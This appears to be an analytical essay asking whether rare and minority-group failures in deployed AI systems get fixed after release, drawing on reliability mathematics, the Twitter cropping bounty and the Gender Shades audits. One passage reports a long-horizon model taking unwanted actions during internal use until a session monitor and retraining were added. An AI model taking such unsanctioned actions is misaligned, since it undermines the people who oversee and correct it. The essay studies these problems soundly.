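# Do rare and minority-group failures in deployed AI systems get fixed after release?

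## What release-then-patch assumes, and what counts as a fix

Release-then-patch means releasing an artificial intelligence (AI) system that still has rare failures, some known and some not, and relying on feedback from use to find and fix them. Software companies have long worked this way. AI developers have an extra reason to do so. Their systems learn their behaviour from data, so people have to find out how they will fail by trying them rather than by reading the code.

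Tail-case failures are those that are rare across all use, either because they affect a small group of users or because only an unusual input triggers them. For instance, a speech recogniser may garble one regional accent. If feedback from use leads to a repair, early release gives speakers of that accent a period of bad service followed by a better product. If it doesn't, they continue to get bad service, while the benefits of early release go mostly to other people. Researchers and journalists have tested several such systems more than once, years apart, so we can partly answer which of these happens.

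### The case for learning from use

OpenAI has long argued for a form of this practice, which it calls iterative deployment. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company reviewed almost two years of giving outside developers access to GPT-3, an early language model. It wrote that deployment had taught it about safety and misuse "far more than would have been possible through research alone". The company had prepared for political disinformation and malware, but it also got spam for dubious medical products and users role-playing racist fantasies. It had capped the length of generated texts because earlier influence operations had relied on long misleading articles, but a pilot then showed that such limits had little effect on rule-breaking. Existing test sets often missed the risks that the company met in practice. Some measured only one narrow thing, such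 as gender bias about occupations, and some used multiple-choice questions, although users mostly want free text.

OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) gives the reason for releasing a system and then patching it: "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". Nobody can predict every way people will use or abuse a system, so the developer releases it to a slowly widening group, watches for problems, and corrects them. Before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside testers who spoke 45 languages between them, according to its entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a scheme in which AI developers describe their safety practices. Even this serious effort probably left only a few testers for most of those languages, let alone for a dialect or a speech impairment within one.

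Another argument for release depends on AI ability growing in steps. If it does, each system yields lessons for the next, society has time to adapt, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", as OpenAI wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment*. If ability instead came in one great jump, the safe course would be to hold back today's systems, as OpenAI at first did with GPT-2 in 2019. *How we think about safety and alignment* also concedes that lessons from earlier models are "not definitive" for later ones, and that some future model may be too risky for general release, in which case OpenAI might restrict it to trusted users.

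OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Ten years* (2025) that iterative deployment was controversial at first but had since become the industry standard. In *Our principles* (2026), he called it one of "the most important things we've figured out", though not the company's only safety strategy, and promised that "we will learn quickly and course-correct".

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a model that could work unattended for very long periods. During limited use by OpenAI's own staff, the model took unwanted actions that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model further and added a monitor that reviews whole sessions. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had gone wrong. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the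 unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor and restored limited access. The company concluded, "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior." When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the company had tested the model against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to drop its safeguards) from earlier rounds of testing and against difficult requests from real use.

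All this is good evidence that use reveals failures that tests miss. There is less evidence that those failures then get fixed, and hardly any of it concerns small groups of users. The 2022 examples involve misuse, which a company has strong reasons of its own to stop, and the 2026 model was running inside the company, where it was monitored. The closest evidence on ordinary errors dates from 2023, when OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 40% more likely than GPT-3.5 to produce factual content, and that answers ChatGPT users had flagged as wrong were a main source of data for the improvement. Feedback did lead to repair there, but the 40% figure is an average, which can improve while one group's error rate stays the same. The September 2026 overview singles out only one demographic group, users under 18.

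OpenAI does not promise in these statements that use will close every rare gap. Developers also know the gaps exist. In OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models*, a set of joint recommendations, language model providers warned that their products, if unchecked, may "fail to work for some groups".

### Frequent for a few, or seldom for anyone

Suppose a voice assistant handles a million requests a day and gets 3,000 of them wrong. The overall error rate is 0.3%, however those errors are distributed. If they are spread evenly, a user who makes ten requests a day gets about one error a month. But if they all fall on speakers of one dialect, who make 1% of the requests, the assistant gets 30% of those speakers' requests wrong, and one who makes ten requests a day gets about three errors daily.

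The feedback differs as much as the burden. The dialect speakers know that the assistant fails them, but they are few, and some will stop using it, which removes their errors from the company's data. A failure that rarely happens to anyone produces scattered complaints from people who don't know that others had the same problem. The repairs differ too. More recordings of the dialect would probably help its speakers, but engineers have to find out what triggers a scattered failure before they can fix it. Some failures are rare in both ways. For example, an offensive photo label might be applied only to dark-skinned people, and only in a few of their pictures.

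### From notice to check

For feedback to end in a repair, seven things have to happen, more or less in this order:

1. Someone notices the failure.
2. Someone reports it to people who can act on it.
3. Engineers reproduce it.
4. Managers give it priority over other work.
5. Engineers repair it.
6. Whoever runs the system installs the repaired version.
7. Someone tests that version on the kind of case that failed.

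If each of the seven steps succeeds 90% of the time, given that the earlier ones did, 48% of failures get fixed on the first pass (0.9⁷). If each succeeds 80% of the time, 21% do. These figures are only illustrative, and somewhat pessimistic, because a failure that is dropped at one step can be raised again by the next complaint. Still, a developer could be fairly good at every step and leave about half of its rare failures unrepaired on the first pass.

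Whether a failure gets noticed depends on whom it harms. Someone wrongly identified by a police face search never used the software and may not learn that a search took place. Someone whose comment was hidden by a filter may see that it is gone without knowing that the filter misclassified it. Even when users can see an error, a rare one may not appear until the system has been used a very large number of times.

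A failure is hardest to reproduce when the system's output varies from run to run. OpenAI noted that in its July 2026 replays, the model would not necessarily repeat the same unwanted action, partly because of randomness and partly because engineers could not rebuild the setting exactly. Those engineers had records of the original sessions, while an outside user often has only one screenshot.

Judging by arithmetic alone, I expect small groups to be most at risk when developers decide which failures to fix first. In the voice assistant example, halving the dialect speakers' errors would raise overall accuracy from 99.7% to 99.85%, and a manager watching the average might not notice. Unclear rules also delay fixes. OpenAI admitted in 2022 that it had taken longer to deal with some kinds of misuse for which it had no clear policy.

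Installing a fix is nearly automatic when a system runs on the developer's own servers, since a new version can reach every user at once. Software that a customer runs on its own machines stays unchanged until the customer upgrades. A police force can therefore keep searching with the old version even after the developer has a working fix.

Outside auditors supply much of the evidence at both ends of the chain. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as an independent assessment of a specific system, aimed at accountability. It collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with work by journalists, regulators, law firms and others. It found that only some audits led to the results the auditors wanted, and that product recalls, redesigns and similar effects were fairly uncommon. The paper divides an audit into four stages: discovering a harm, setting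 a standard, measuring performance and telling people about the result. All four come before any repair, so even an auditor who does them well depends on the company for everything that follows, and often has little access to the information needed to check on it.

### Six outcomes and the evidence for each

An announcement that a developer has changed something says little about what became of the failure.

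| Outcome | What has happened | Evidence that shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | The system handles the failing cases correctly | A test of the version in use, on the old cases and on fresh ones of the same kind |
| Partial reduction | Errors have fallen, but the failure persists | The same test, with a separate error rate for each group |
| Suppression | The developer has blocked the output or feature in which the failure showed, and the underlying ability is as it was | The system refuses or returns nothing for the blocked cases, including those it ought to handle |
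| Withdrawal | The developer has taken the product or feature out of use | An announcement, or loss of access |
| Regression | The failure has returned or worsened in a later version | Comparable tests of an earlier and a later version, with the worse result on the later one |
| No change | The failure persists at about the same rate | A re-audit, meaning a repeat of an earlier test on a later version of the same system |

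Fresh cases matter because a developer who knows the published test can tune the system to it, and the system may then improve only on that test. Sample size also matters, especially for small groups, where test sets tend to be small. If a recogniser fails on 20 of 100 speakers one year and 15 of another 100 the next, the five-point improvement has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so it could easily be chance. Where nobody has repeated the test, the outcome is unknown, which is not the same as finding no change.

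Suppression is sometimes the right choice because it can stop an insulting output the same day, while a repair might take months. But users lose whatever the blocked feature did for them, and once the complaints stop, developers face much less pressure to make the repair.

A developer or customer can also change the results without improving the system, by moving the threshold, the score above which the system reports a match or flags a text. For example, police might use a face-matching program that scores the likeness of two photographs from 0 to 100. They run 100 searches for people from group A and 100 for people from group B, none of whom is in the database. With the threshold at 80, the program returns a false match in 2 of the group A searches and 10 of the group B searches. At 90, it returns none for A and 2 for B. The difference has shrunk from 8 percentage points to 2, but the program's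 ability to tell faces apart has not changed. The higher threshold also makes the program miss more people who are in the database. It might find 95 in 100 of them at 80 but only 85 at 90. An officer who misses those ten matches may be able to lower the threshold again. A fair test therefore has to report both false matches and missed matches, at the threshold people actually use.

### Measuring the gap and the delay

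The error gap is the difference in error rate between the worst-served and best-served groups. Suppose a new version cuts the error rate from 20% to 10% for one group and from 10% to 4% for another. The gap narrows from 10 percentage points to 6, but the worse-served group's error rate rises from twice the other group's to two and a half times. The developer and a critic could therefore disagree about whether the disparity has shrunk while both citing accurate figures.

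If the worse-served group's success rate rises from 80% to 90% and the other group's from 90% to 96%, the ratio of their success rates moves closer to equality, from 0.89 to 0.94, but the ratio of their error rates moves further from it, from 2 to 2.5. The gap in percentage points better shows how much extra harm falls on the worse-served group (100 extra failures per 1,000 uses before the change, 60 after), and the ratio of error rates better shows whether the improvement was evenly shared. Neither can replace the group's own error rate, because a gap also narrows when the best-served group's results get worse.

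Time to fix runs from the first documented notice of a failure until people are using a version that a test shows to be repaired. The result depends heavily on which start and end dates are used. Suppose users post complaints about a speech recogniser in January 2020. Researchers publish a study of the problem in January 2021, and the developer announces a better model that March. The main customer installs it in January 2022, and an independent test confirms the repair in June. The time to fix is 29 months, although only two months passed between the study and the announcement.

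Even the longer count is approximate. It starts late, because people will have encountered the failure before anyone wrote it down, and it may end late, because a repair can be in place for months before anyone tests it. If nobody tests it, the count has no end date, and we can say only that the failure has been open for at least a certain number of years. Leaving such cases out of an average would make repair look faster than it is, because the failures that nobody has fixed are often the ones that have been open longest.

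## How user feedback finds rare failures, and why it is slow

Even if engineers heard about every failure the first time it happened to anyone and fixed it permanently, patching after release would still eliminate rare failures slowly. Users can't report a failure until it happens, and a rare failure can take a long time to happen even once.

### What is left after n uses

Say a system has many types of failure, each with its own small probability p of occurring in any one use. A type survives n uses only if none of them triggered it, and the chance of that is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it survives, it spoils the next use with probability p. Multiplying the two and adding up over all the types gives the failure rate to expect after n uses:

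Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ

A system might have ten common types of failure that each occur once in 1,000 uses, and 10,000 rare types that each occur once in a million. Each group causes failures in 1% of uses, so the system starts with a failure rate of 2%.

| Uses so far | Failures from common types | Failures from rare types | Total failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | 1.00% | 2.00% |
| 10,000 | 0.00% | 0.99% | 0.99% |
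| 100,000 | 0.00% | 0.90% | 0.90% |
| 200,000 | 0.00% | 0.82% | 0.82% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00% | 0.37% | 0.37% |

The failure rate halves over the first 10,000 uses, which a developer could fairly cite as proof that feedback works. It then falls by less than a tenth of a percentage point over the next 90,000 uses, and by less than a tenth again over the 100,000 after that. By the 100,000th use, engineers have made about 960 repairs. Ten of them removed half of all the failures, and the other 950 together removed about a twentieth.

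After n uses, the failure types that do the most remaining damage are those that occur about once in n uses. More common types have already appeared, and much rarer ones hardly matter yet. *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) describes a worst-case bound that the researcher Bishop derived from this. If a failure type occurs with probability p per use, its expected failure rate after n uses is p(1 − p)ⁿ, which never exceeds about 0.37/n. After a million uses, any one type should therefore cause at most about one failure in 2.7 million uses. This favours learning from use, since no single common failure can stay hidden for long. But the bound holds only if every repair works, no repair affects other faults, and people keep using the system in the same way, which is no longer true when a company launches its product in a new country.

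Real failures vary in frequency. If the i-th most common type has a frequency proportional to i^−a, with a greater than 1, the remaining failure rate falls in proportion to n^−(1−1/a). Hutter (2021) derived this result in *Learning Curve Theory* for a program that memorises labelled examples and makes errors only on items it has never seen, so its error rate is exactly the sum above. Halving the failure rate takes four times as much use when a = 2, eight times as much when a = 1.5, and about 2,000 times as much when a = 1.1, where rare types make up far more of the total.

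How soon users encounter a rare failure depends on how heavily the system is used. The voice assistant with a million requests a day would get through the whole table in a day, and within a week its users would have encountered nearly all of its one-in-a-million failures. If such failures persist for years in a very popular product, the delay must come mainly from what happens after users encounter them. A program run by a single hospital or police force could take years to reach a million uses.

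### Faults that appear once in 5,000 years

Ordinary software shows the same slowdown. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, analysed failures from the testing of a command and control system whose engineers fixed faults as they appeared. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures and 74,364 units, it was 1,054. Total running time had grown nearly twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure had grown less than fourfold, which is roughly what the power law gives for a = 2. This is only one program, but Littlewood and Strigini reported consistently seeing diminishing returns in their work.

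The best-known figures come from Edward Adams's 1984 study of faults in IBM software. He used design errors that customers had reported from 1975 through 1980, according to *Taking Software Seriously* (Ladkin, 2005). About a third of the faults caused errors only about once in every 5,000 years of running time, Littlewood and Strigini wrote. Customers could report these faults because there were many machines, and 5,000 machines running for one year add up to 5,000 years of running time. Only about 2% of the faults caused most of the failures, according to the summary of the study in *Exploring the Role of Diagnosis in Software Failure* (Hatton, 2001).

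Adams studied when customers should install fixes for faults they had not yet encountered. He concluded that most of the benefit came from fixing a small number of common faults, found early in a program's life. For most faults found later, the typical customer would do better to wait until they encountered the fault before installing the fix. Hatton cites Adams's study for the finding that one fix in seven was itself faulty. At that rate, a fix for a fault that would affect a customer once in 5,000 years can easily do more harm than good.

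A competent developer may understand a rare fault and reasonably decide not to fix it, provided that the fault is rare for every user. That reasoning fails when the fault is rare overall but affects the same few people every day. Littlewood and Strigini warned that experienced reliability varies considerably from one user to another.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

A developer cannot use the sum directly to work out how much is left, because it requires the frequencies of failures that nobody has seen. The statistician I. J. Good published a method that avoids this problem and credited it to Alan Turing. The method estimates the chance that the next use will bring a new type of failure as s/n, where s is the number of failure types that have occurred exactly once. In the example above, about 905 types would have occurred exactly once in 100,000 uses, and 905/100,000 is 0.9%, the same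 as the true figure in the table.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, proposed this estimate as a guide to whether software is ready for release. They call it a conservative upper bound, but it exceeds the true probability only on average. In their simulation of 20 equally common bugs, the estimate after 25 encounters averaged 29.3%, against a true value of 27.7%, but it fell below the true value in 47% of the runs. A developer who wanted a reliable upper bound would have to add a margin to the estimate.

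The count also needs data that developers often lack. It has to include every encounter with a bug, but many bug trackers merge duplicate reports, so each bug appears once, s equals n, and the estimate is a useless 100%. The system also has to stay the same during the count, because a bug that engineers fix as soon as it appears cannot occur again. Finally, unreported failures add nothing to s, so the estimate looks better than it should when a group of users does not report its failures.

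Automated testing before release does not remove the need for user data. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes the same estimate for fuzzing, in which a program tests software with many machine-generated inputs. Here the estimate is the chance that the next generated input will reveal something new. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that this chance depends on how the machine picks its inputs, and real people may use the software quite differently.

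Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to anticipate rare failures. For each test prompt, they estimated the probability that a language model would respond with a particular bad behaviour, such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis. The highest of these probabilities grew predictably as the number of prompts increased. They used that trend to forecast behaviours at up to about 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. Developers could use such forecasts to patch a failure before any user encountered it, but only if they had thought to look for that behaviour.

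### A small group in a large average

An average can hide a small group's errors, as it did with the voice assistant's dialect speakers. If 5% of users have a 30% error rate and the other 95% have a 5% error rate, the overall error rate is 6.25%.

The small group's errors spoil 1.5% of all uses, so they would turn up within the first few hundred. The discovery formula therefore does not explain why such a failure would last. But halving the group's error rate lowers the overall rate by only 0.75 points, to 5.5%. The developer could get the same improvement by cutting the majority's error rate from 5% to 4.2%, so a team that judges itself by the average has no reason to prefer either fix.

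Testing by group requires far fewer checks. To tell with reasonable confidence that the overall rate had fallen from 6.25% to 5.5%, a developer would need to check nearly 8,000 randomly chosen uses of each version. To detect the fall from 30% to 15% in the affected group, about 60 of that group's uses of each version would be enough. However, the developer has to know that the group exists and be able to tell who belongs to it.

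The overall error rate can also fall because badly served users leave. If half of them stop using the product and nothing else changes, the rate falls from 6.25% to about 5.6%. On a company's dashboard, that looks almost the same as halving the group's errors.

### Silence is hard to read

The calculation so far assumes that every failure leads to a report. If only a fraction r of encounters lead to a fix, each term of the sum becomes p(1 − rp)ⁿ, and n uses remove about as many rare failures as rn uses did before. If one encounter in 100 led to a fix, the system in the example would have a failure rate of 1.4% after 100,000 uses, instead of 0.9%, and more than a third of the common failures would remain. A group that reports half as often as others has to wait about twice as long for the same repairs.

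Few records can be used to check how reporting differs between groups. In *What do we know about software reliability?*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Derek Jones (2020) said that most fault data include neither the number of users nor any other measure of use. Adams's study is one of the exceptions, because IBM charged customers by how much they used the machines. Without such a measure, ten complaints from a small community might mean that the product works well there, that few people there use it, or that most users there have stopped complaining.

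Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, found that a low count of known faults can be misleading. In two releases of a large commercial system, almost all the faults that engineers found before release were in modules that later caused almost no trouble in use. Fenton and Neil suggested that the modules with few known faults may simply have had little testing, but they had no data on testing effort to confirm this. Similarly, a user group that makes few complaints may still have many problems, and a developer who ranks problems by number of complaints will tend to work on those of the people who complain most.

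Users can't report some failures because they would have to see other people's results to notice them. Twitter used to crop photographs automatically with a program that predicted which part of a picture people would want to see first. Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes of Twitter's decision to open up its image-cropping algorithm* (2021) recounts that in September 2020 Colin Madland, a white PhD student, tweeted that the program favoured his face over a Black colleague's. Madland had two faces to compare, but someone who posted only her own portrait might have seen a poor crop without any way of knowing that other people got better ones. After his tweet, other users spent the weekend running their own tests on people of different races, genders and ages.

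Twitter then assessed the program for itself and confirmed that it did not treat people equally. In May 2021, about eight months after Madland's tweet, Twitter began to show photos of standard proportions uncropped in its mobile timeline, according to *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge*. Twitter stopped using the program on these photos instead of repairing it, which was probably sensible, since people can crop their own pictures.

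### Paying outsiders to look

Twitter then paid people to find more failures in the same program. Software companies have long offered "bug bounties" for security flaws, and on 30 July 2021 Twitter opened what it billed as the first such contest for algorithmic bias. It gave participants the cropping code and announced the winners about ten days later, with $7,000 in prizes, Tech Brew reported. The winning entry showed that the program favored slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned faces, according to Arab News' *Twitter competition reveals bias in image-cropping algorithm* (2021). The Next Web's *Twitter's image-cropping algorithm marginalizes elderly, disabled, and Arabic* (2021) reported that participants also found problems affecting elderly people, disabled people and Arabic.

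A bounty can find rare failures faster than ordinary use because participants choose the inputs. Someone who suspects a failure that appears once in a million ordinary uses can find it in an afternoon by collecting the right photographs. In ten days, participants in Twitter's contest found a set of biases beyond the one that had made the news. The contest provides no evidence on whether such failures get fixed, though, because Twitter had already largely stopped using the program being tested.

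Opening this algorithm to outside testing also carried little risk and cost Twitter little. AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* praised the experiment but called the algorithm relatively unimportant, and pointed out that anyone could already have tested it by posting pictures from a dummy account. Opening the algorithm that ranks people's timelines, or the one that matches them with advertisements, would have been a far greater step. The five winners received an average of $1,400 each, which is not much for skilled work.

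### Legal duties to keep watching

Developers can also look for failures without waiting for complaints or contests. The European Union's AI Act requires this for systems it classes as high-risk, which include remote biometric identification but not normally photo albums or voice assistants. Providers must monitor a system's performance and risks after it goes on the market. The law firm Cobalt stresses in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that this "post-market monitoring" is a continuing duty that needs ongoing funding.

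The start date of the monitoring duty is unclear. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone the main requirements for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as biometric identification, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU product laws. It did not postpone the articles on monitoring and on reporting serious incidents, which are in a different chapter. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI* therefore lists them as applicable since 2 August 2026 for AI in some of those products. But the amendment did postpone the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, so it is doubtful whether anyone could enforce the monitoring duty yet. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance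 on monitoring plans, including an optional template for providers.

If a high-risk system is on the market before the new requirements start to apply, the Act covers it only if its design later changes significantly. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Other providers have a reason to leave a flawed system as it is, because redesigning it to serve a small group better might make the whole Act apply. That risk depends largely on what regulators regard as a significant change.

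Another part of the amendment could help small groups more directly. A developer needs sensitive personal data to measure error rates by ethnicity or disability, and EU law restricts the use of such data. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems process it to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. The European Union has now extended that permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to the providers and users of other AI systems. Companies do not have to use this permission, so they can still avoid measuring their error rates for small groups. In the United States, by contrast, driverless-car companies have to report crashes whether or not anyone complains.

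### Repairs that nobody asked for

The arithmetic above treats failures as separate items that engineers remove one at a time. That fits a program with thousands of unrelated coding mistakes, but it may fit a trained model badly. Training a speech recogniser on more varied voices may improve it for an accent that nobody complained about, because the accent shares sounds with others in the data. Hutter's program only memorises, but he listed models that generalise among the possible extensions of his theory.

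If general improvement works like that, it could easily reduce failures faster than feedback does. In the earlier example, the system with 10,000 rare failure types had a failure rate of 0.9% after 100,000 uses. A new model that handled 70% of the remaining types correctly would immediately cut that rate to 0.27%. Patching failures one by one would take another 1.2 million uses to reach the same rate, even with perfect reporting. General improvement would also help with failures that are hard to reproduce, since nobody would have to find out what triggered them.

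General improvement from new models is the best reason to expect rare failures to be fixed sooner than the discovery formula implies. But a new model can also break things that used to work, and the improvement may not reach everyone. Models learn most readily what is common in their training data. If a dialect supplies one recording in 10,000, its speakers may be among the last to benefit from general improvement, as they are with patches.

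The cases can help show whether general improvement in the models or public pressure did more to reduce these failures. If general improvement did more, errors should fall by about the same proportion for groups that no audit or news story singled out as for the majority, and products that escaped public criticism should improve about as much as those that attracted it. The gains should appear when developers adopt a better general model, and they should hold up on new test cases. If the gains are confined to the companies and groups that critics named, public pressure probably did more. Speech recognition may offer the clearest test, because several companies have replaced their underlying models while researchers kept measuring the same kinds of speakers.

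Even if general model improvement clearly fixed rare failures, that would only partly support release-then-patch. The policy's rationale is that users should put up with failures because their experience leads to the repair. If a better model would have fixed those failures anyway, the people who met them early put up with them without contributing much to the fix, unless the developer needed the data or income from early use to build that model.

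## Gender classification software after the Gender Shades audit

Gender classification software labels a photograph of a face "male" or "female". Companies sell it for uses such as marketing and surveillance, usually as part of a larger service that also estimates age or detects smiles. A customer's software sends a photograph to the service through an application programming interface (API) and gets an answer back. In 2017, two researchers measured how often three of these services misclassified people from different groups. They named the companies in early 2018, and a repeat of the test that August showed large improvements.

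### How the failure came to light

As a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Joy Buolamwini worked on an art installation that people controlled by moving their heads. Its commercial face-tracking program was unreliable for darker-skinned users, so a lighter-skinned member of the team had to demonstrate the installation, according to MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*. Buolamwini, who is Black, then tried photographs of herself on several commercial services. Some didn't detect a face, and the rest consistently got her gender wrong.

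Buolamwini had encountered the failure as an ordinary user and responded with a study. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) first examined two standard sets of test photographs and found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other. They then built their own set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because their parliaments include many women and because the African and Nordic populations lie towards opposite ends of the range of skin colour.

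A dermatologist assigned each person a type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). Buolamwini and Gebru counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker, then split each group by gender. Darker-skinned women were the smallest of the four groups, with about 270 people.

In April and May 2017, Gender Shades ran the portraits through the gender classification services of Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a product of the Chinese company Megvii. Overall error rates were 6.3% for Microsoft, 12.1% for IBM and 10.0% for Face++. For lighter-skinned men, no service's error rate exceeded 0.8%. For darker-skinned women, the rates were 20.8% for Microsoft, 34.7% for IBM and 34.5% for Face++. Among women with the darkest skin type, two of the services had error rates of nearly 47%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

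The pictures were easy to classify because they were posed and taken with the subjects' cooperation. Poorer photography in the African parliaments could have explained some of the difference, so Buolamwini and Gebru also looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and members had a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's software made no errors on the South African men or lighter-skinned women, but misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru cautioned that skin colour might not be the whole cause, because it may correlate with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were scarce in the companies' training data.

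### Private notice before public names

The auditors borrowed their procedure from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw tells the company privately and gives it time to respond before telling the public. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, described how this worked for Gender Shades, and they proposed "coordinated bias disclosure" as a general practice:

1. In May 2017, the auditors documented the error rates.
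2. On 19 December 2017, they sent the paper to the three companies, without company names in it.
3. On 9 February 2018, *The New York Times* reported the results and linked to the published paper, which named the companies.
4. On 24 February, Buolamwini presented the study at an academic conference, along with IBM's results for an updated version of its service.

The companies had 52 days between the private notice and the newspaper article. In computer security, such a delay also hides the flaw from attackers, but attackers had little to gain from this failure, so the delay mainly gave the companies time to prepare a response. The auditors had reason to name several companies at once, because each would see that its competitors were under the same pressure.

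### The re-audit of August 2018

All three companies released new versions, and on 21 August 2018 the auditors ran the parliamentary portraits through them. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, a small face recognition company, neither of which had been in the first audit. The table gives each company's error gap across the four groups, in percentage points.

| Company | New version, days after private notice | Error gap, May 2017 | Error gap, August 2018 |
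|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 66 | 34.4 | 16.71 |
| Microsoft | 189 | 20.8 | 1.52 |
| Face++ | 190 | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | not in the first audit | unknown | 31.37 |
| Kairos | not in the first audit | unknown | 22.5 |

Microsoft and Face++ each closed about nine-tenths of their gap, and IBM closed about half. The number of darker-skinned women Microsoft misclassified fell from about 56 to about four, a drop far too large to be due to chance. Darker-skinned women were still the worst-served group at all three companies.

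Overall error on the benchmark fell by 5.7 to 8.3 points. Darker-skinned women made up a fifth of the portraits, so the repair for that group clearly lowered the average.

The auditors had not given the benchmark to any company, so these gains are unlikely to come simply from training on it, although the paper contained enough detail for anyone to collect the same portraits from parliamentary websites. For Microsoft and Face++, the time to fix on this benchmark was about eight months, measured from private notice to re-audit, though the new versions were out after six.

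IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while the auditors found 16.97%. The figures differed mainly because IBM left out every answer to which its service had assigned a confidence score below 99%, and the auditors counted all answers. IBM also tested on its own replica of the benchmark.

Such a cut-off lowers the error rate most where the software is least sure. Buolamwini and Gebru showed that in the 2017 test, IBM's confidence scores were close to 100% for lighter-skinned people but ranged from roughly 75% to 100% for darker-skinned women. If the software gets 17 of 100 darker-skinned women wrong, and 42 of the 100 answers, including 15 of the wrong ones, fall below the cut-off, two errors remain in 58 answers, or 3.4%. A customer who applied the same cut-off would see few errors but get no usable answer for 42 of the 100 women. IBM's figure was therefore accurate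 for customers who discard uncertain answers, but far too low for those who use every answer.

### Whether naming the companies caused the repair

In August 2018, Amazon and Kairos did about as badly on darker-skinned women as the three named companies had done 15 months earlier. They can't serve as a control group for the effect of publicity, because nobody had tested them on these portraits in 2017. If Amazon had been wrong about half of the darker-skinned women then, it would have improved about as much as Microsoft without being named. Its error rate could even have been above 50%, since a program that labels nearly everyone male is wrong about most women. Raji and Buolamwini, who revised their paper in 2023, accept that the test allows no conclusion about how fast the unnamed companies were improving.

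The companies' own accounts differ. IBM's new version probably owed little to the disclosure. In February 2018 Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson system, told MIT Media Lab that IBM had been working on the new model for "roughly eight to nine months" and that it "isn't specifically a response to [Buolamwini's] paper". By his account, work began in about May or June 2017, half a year before the private notice. IBM did take up the questions Buolamwini had raised and tested the model against her benchmark. Its gap narrowed less than any other company's.

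Microsoft's case is the clearest evidence of the audit's influence. When Microsoft announced its update in June 2018, it said the improvement addressed recent concerns about accuracy across skin tones, and it linked to the Gender Shades project. Its engineers had expanded and revised their training and test data, begun collecting more data with skin tone, gender and age in mind, and improved the classifier. Microsoft said error rates for darker-skinned people had fallen by a factor of up to 20. The auditors' figures for darker-skinned women give a factor of about 14, which is reasonably close. Gebru had joined Microsoft's research arm by then, and my guess is that this may have helped the findings reach the right people. Face++ released its updated version one day after Microsoft. The auditors found little comment from Face++, but they searched only English-language sources.

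Kairos responded publicly to the first audit, although it had not been named, and wrote that it was "our responsibility as a Face Recognition provider to respond to this research". That awareness was not enough to fix the problem by August 2018, when its software still misclassified more than a fifth of darker-skinned women. Kairos was much smaller than IBM or Microsoft, so it may have lacked the data or staff to move as quickly.

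The next round of testing supports the case for naming companies. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai in October 2019, about nine months after Amazon's poor results became public. It used CelebSET, a new set of 1,600 photographs of 80 celebrities, divided equally among the same four kinds of group. The gender error gap was 0.25 points for Microsoft and 0.50 for Amazon, which had released a new version after the second audit. The gap was 19.10 points for Clarifai, which no earlier audit had covered.

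Clarifai's result shows that general progress in the industry had not closed the gap everywhere by late 2019. Clarifai too has no earlier figure for comparison, and Amazon's two results come from different sets of faces. Still, large gaps turned up at companies that had escaped criticism in 2018 and again in 2019, and Amazon's gap seems to have closed after the company was named. Being named probably sped up the repair, at least at Microsoft and Amazon, but nobody can say by how much without testing an unnamed company at two dates.

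### Other tasks and other faces

The companies had far less success with tasks critics had not measured. Raji and colleagues tested age estimation on the same celebrity photographs, counting an estimate as correct if it was within eight years of the true age. Microsoft's and Amazon's systems were each about 29 percentage points less accurate for darker-skinned women than for the best-served group. Raji and colleagues suggested that audits may push companies to fix only the task that was audited.

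That is plausible, but the age results are weak evidence for it. Estimating age is harder than choosing between two labels, and nobody had measured the age gap before, so that gap may have been shrinking too. The lighter-skinned women in CelebSET also had an average age of 32, compared with 37 for the darker-skinned women, so part of the gap may come from age rather than skin colour.

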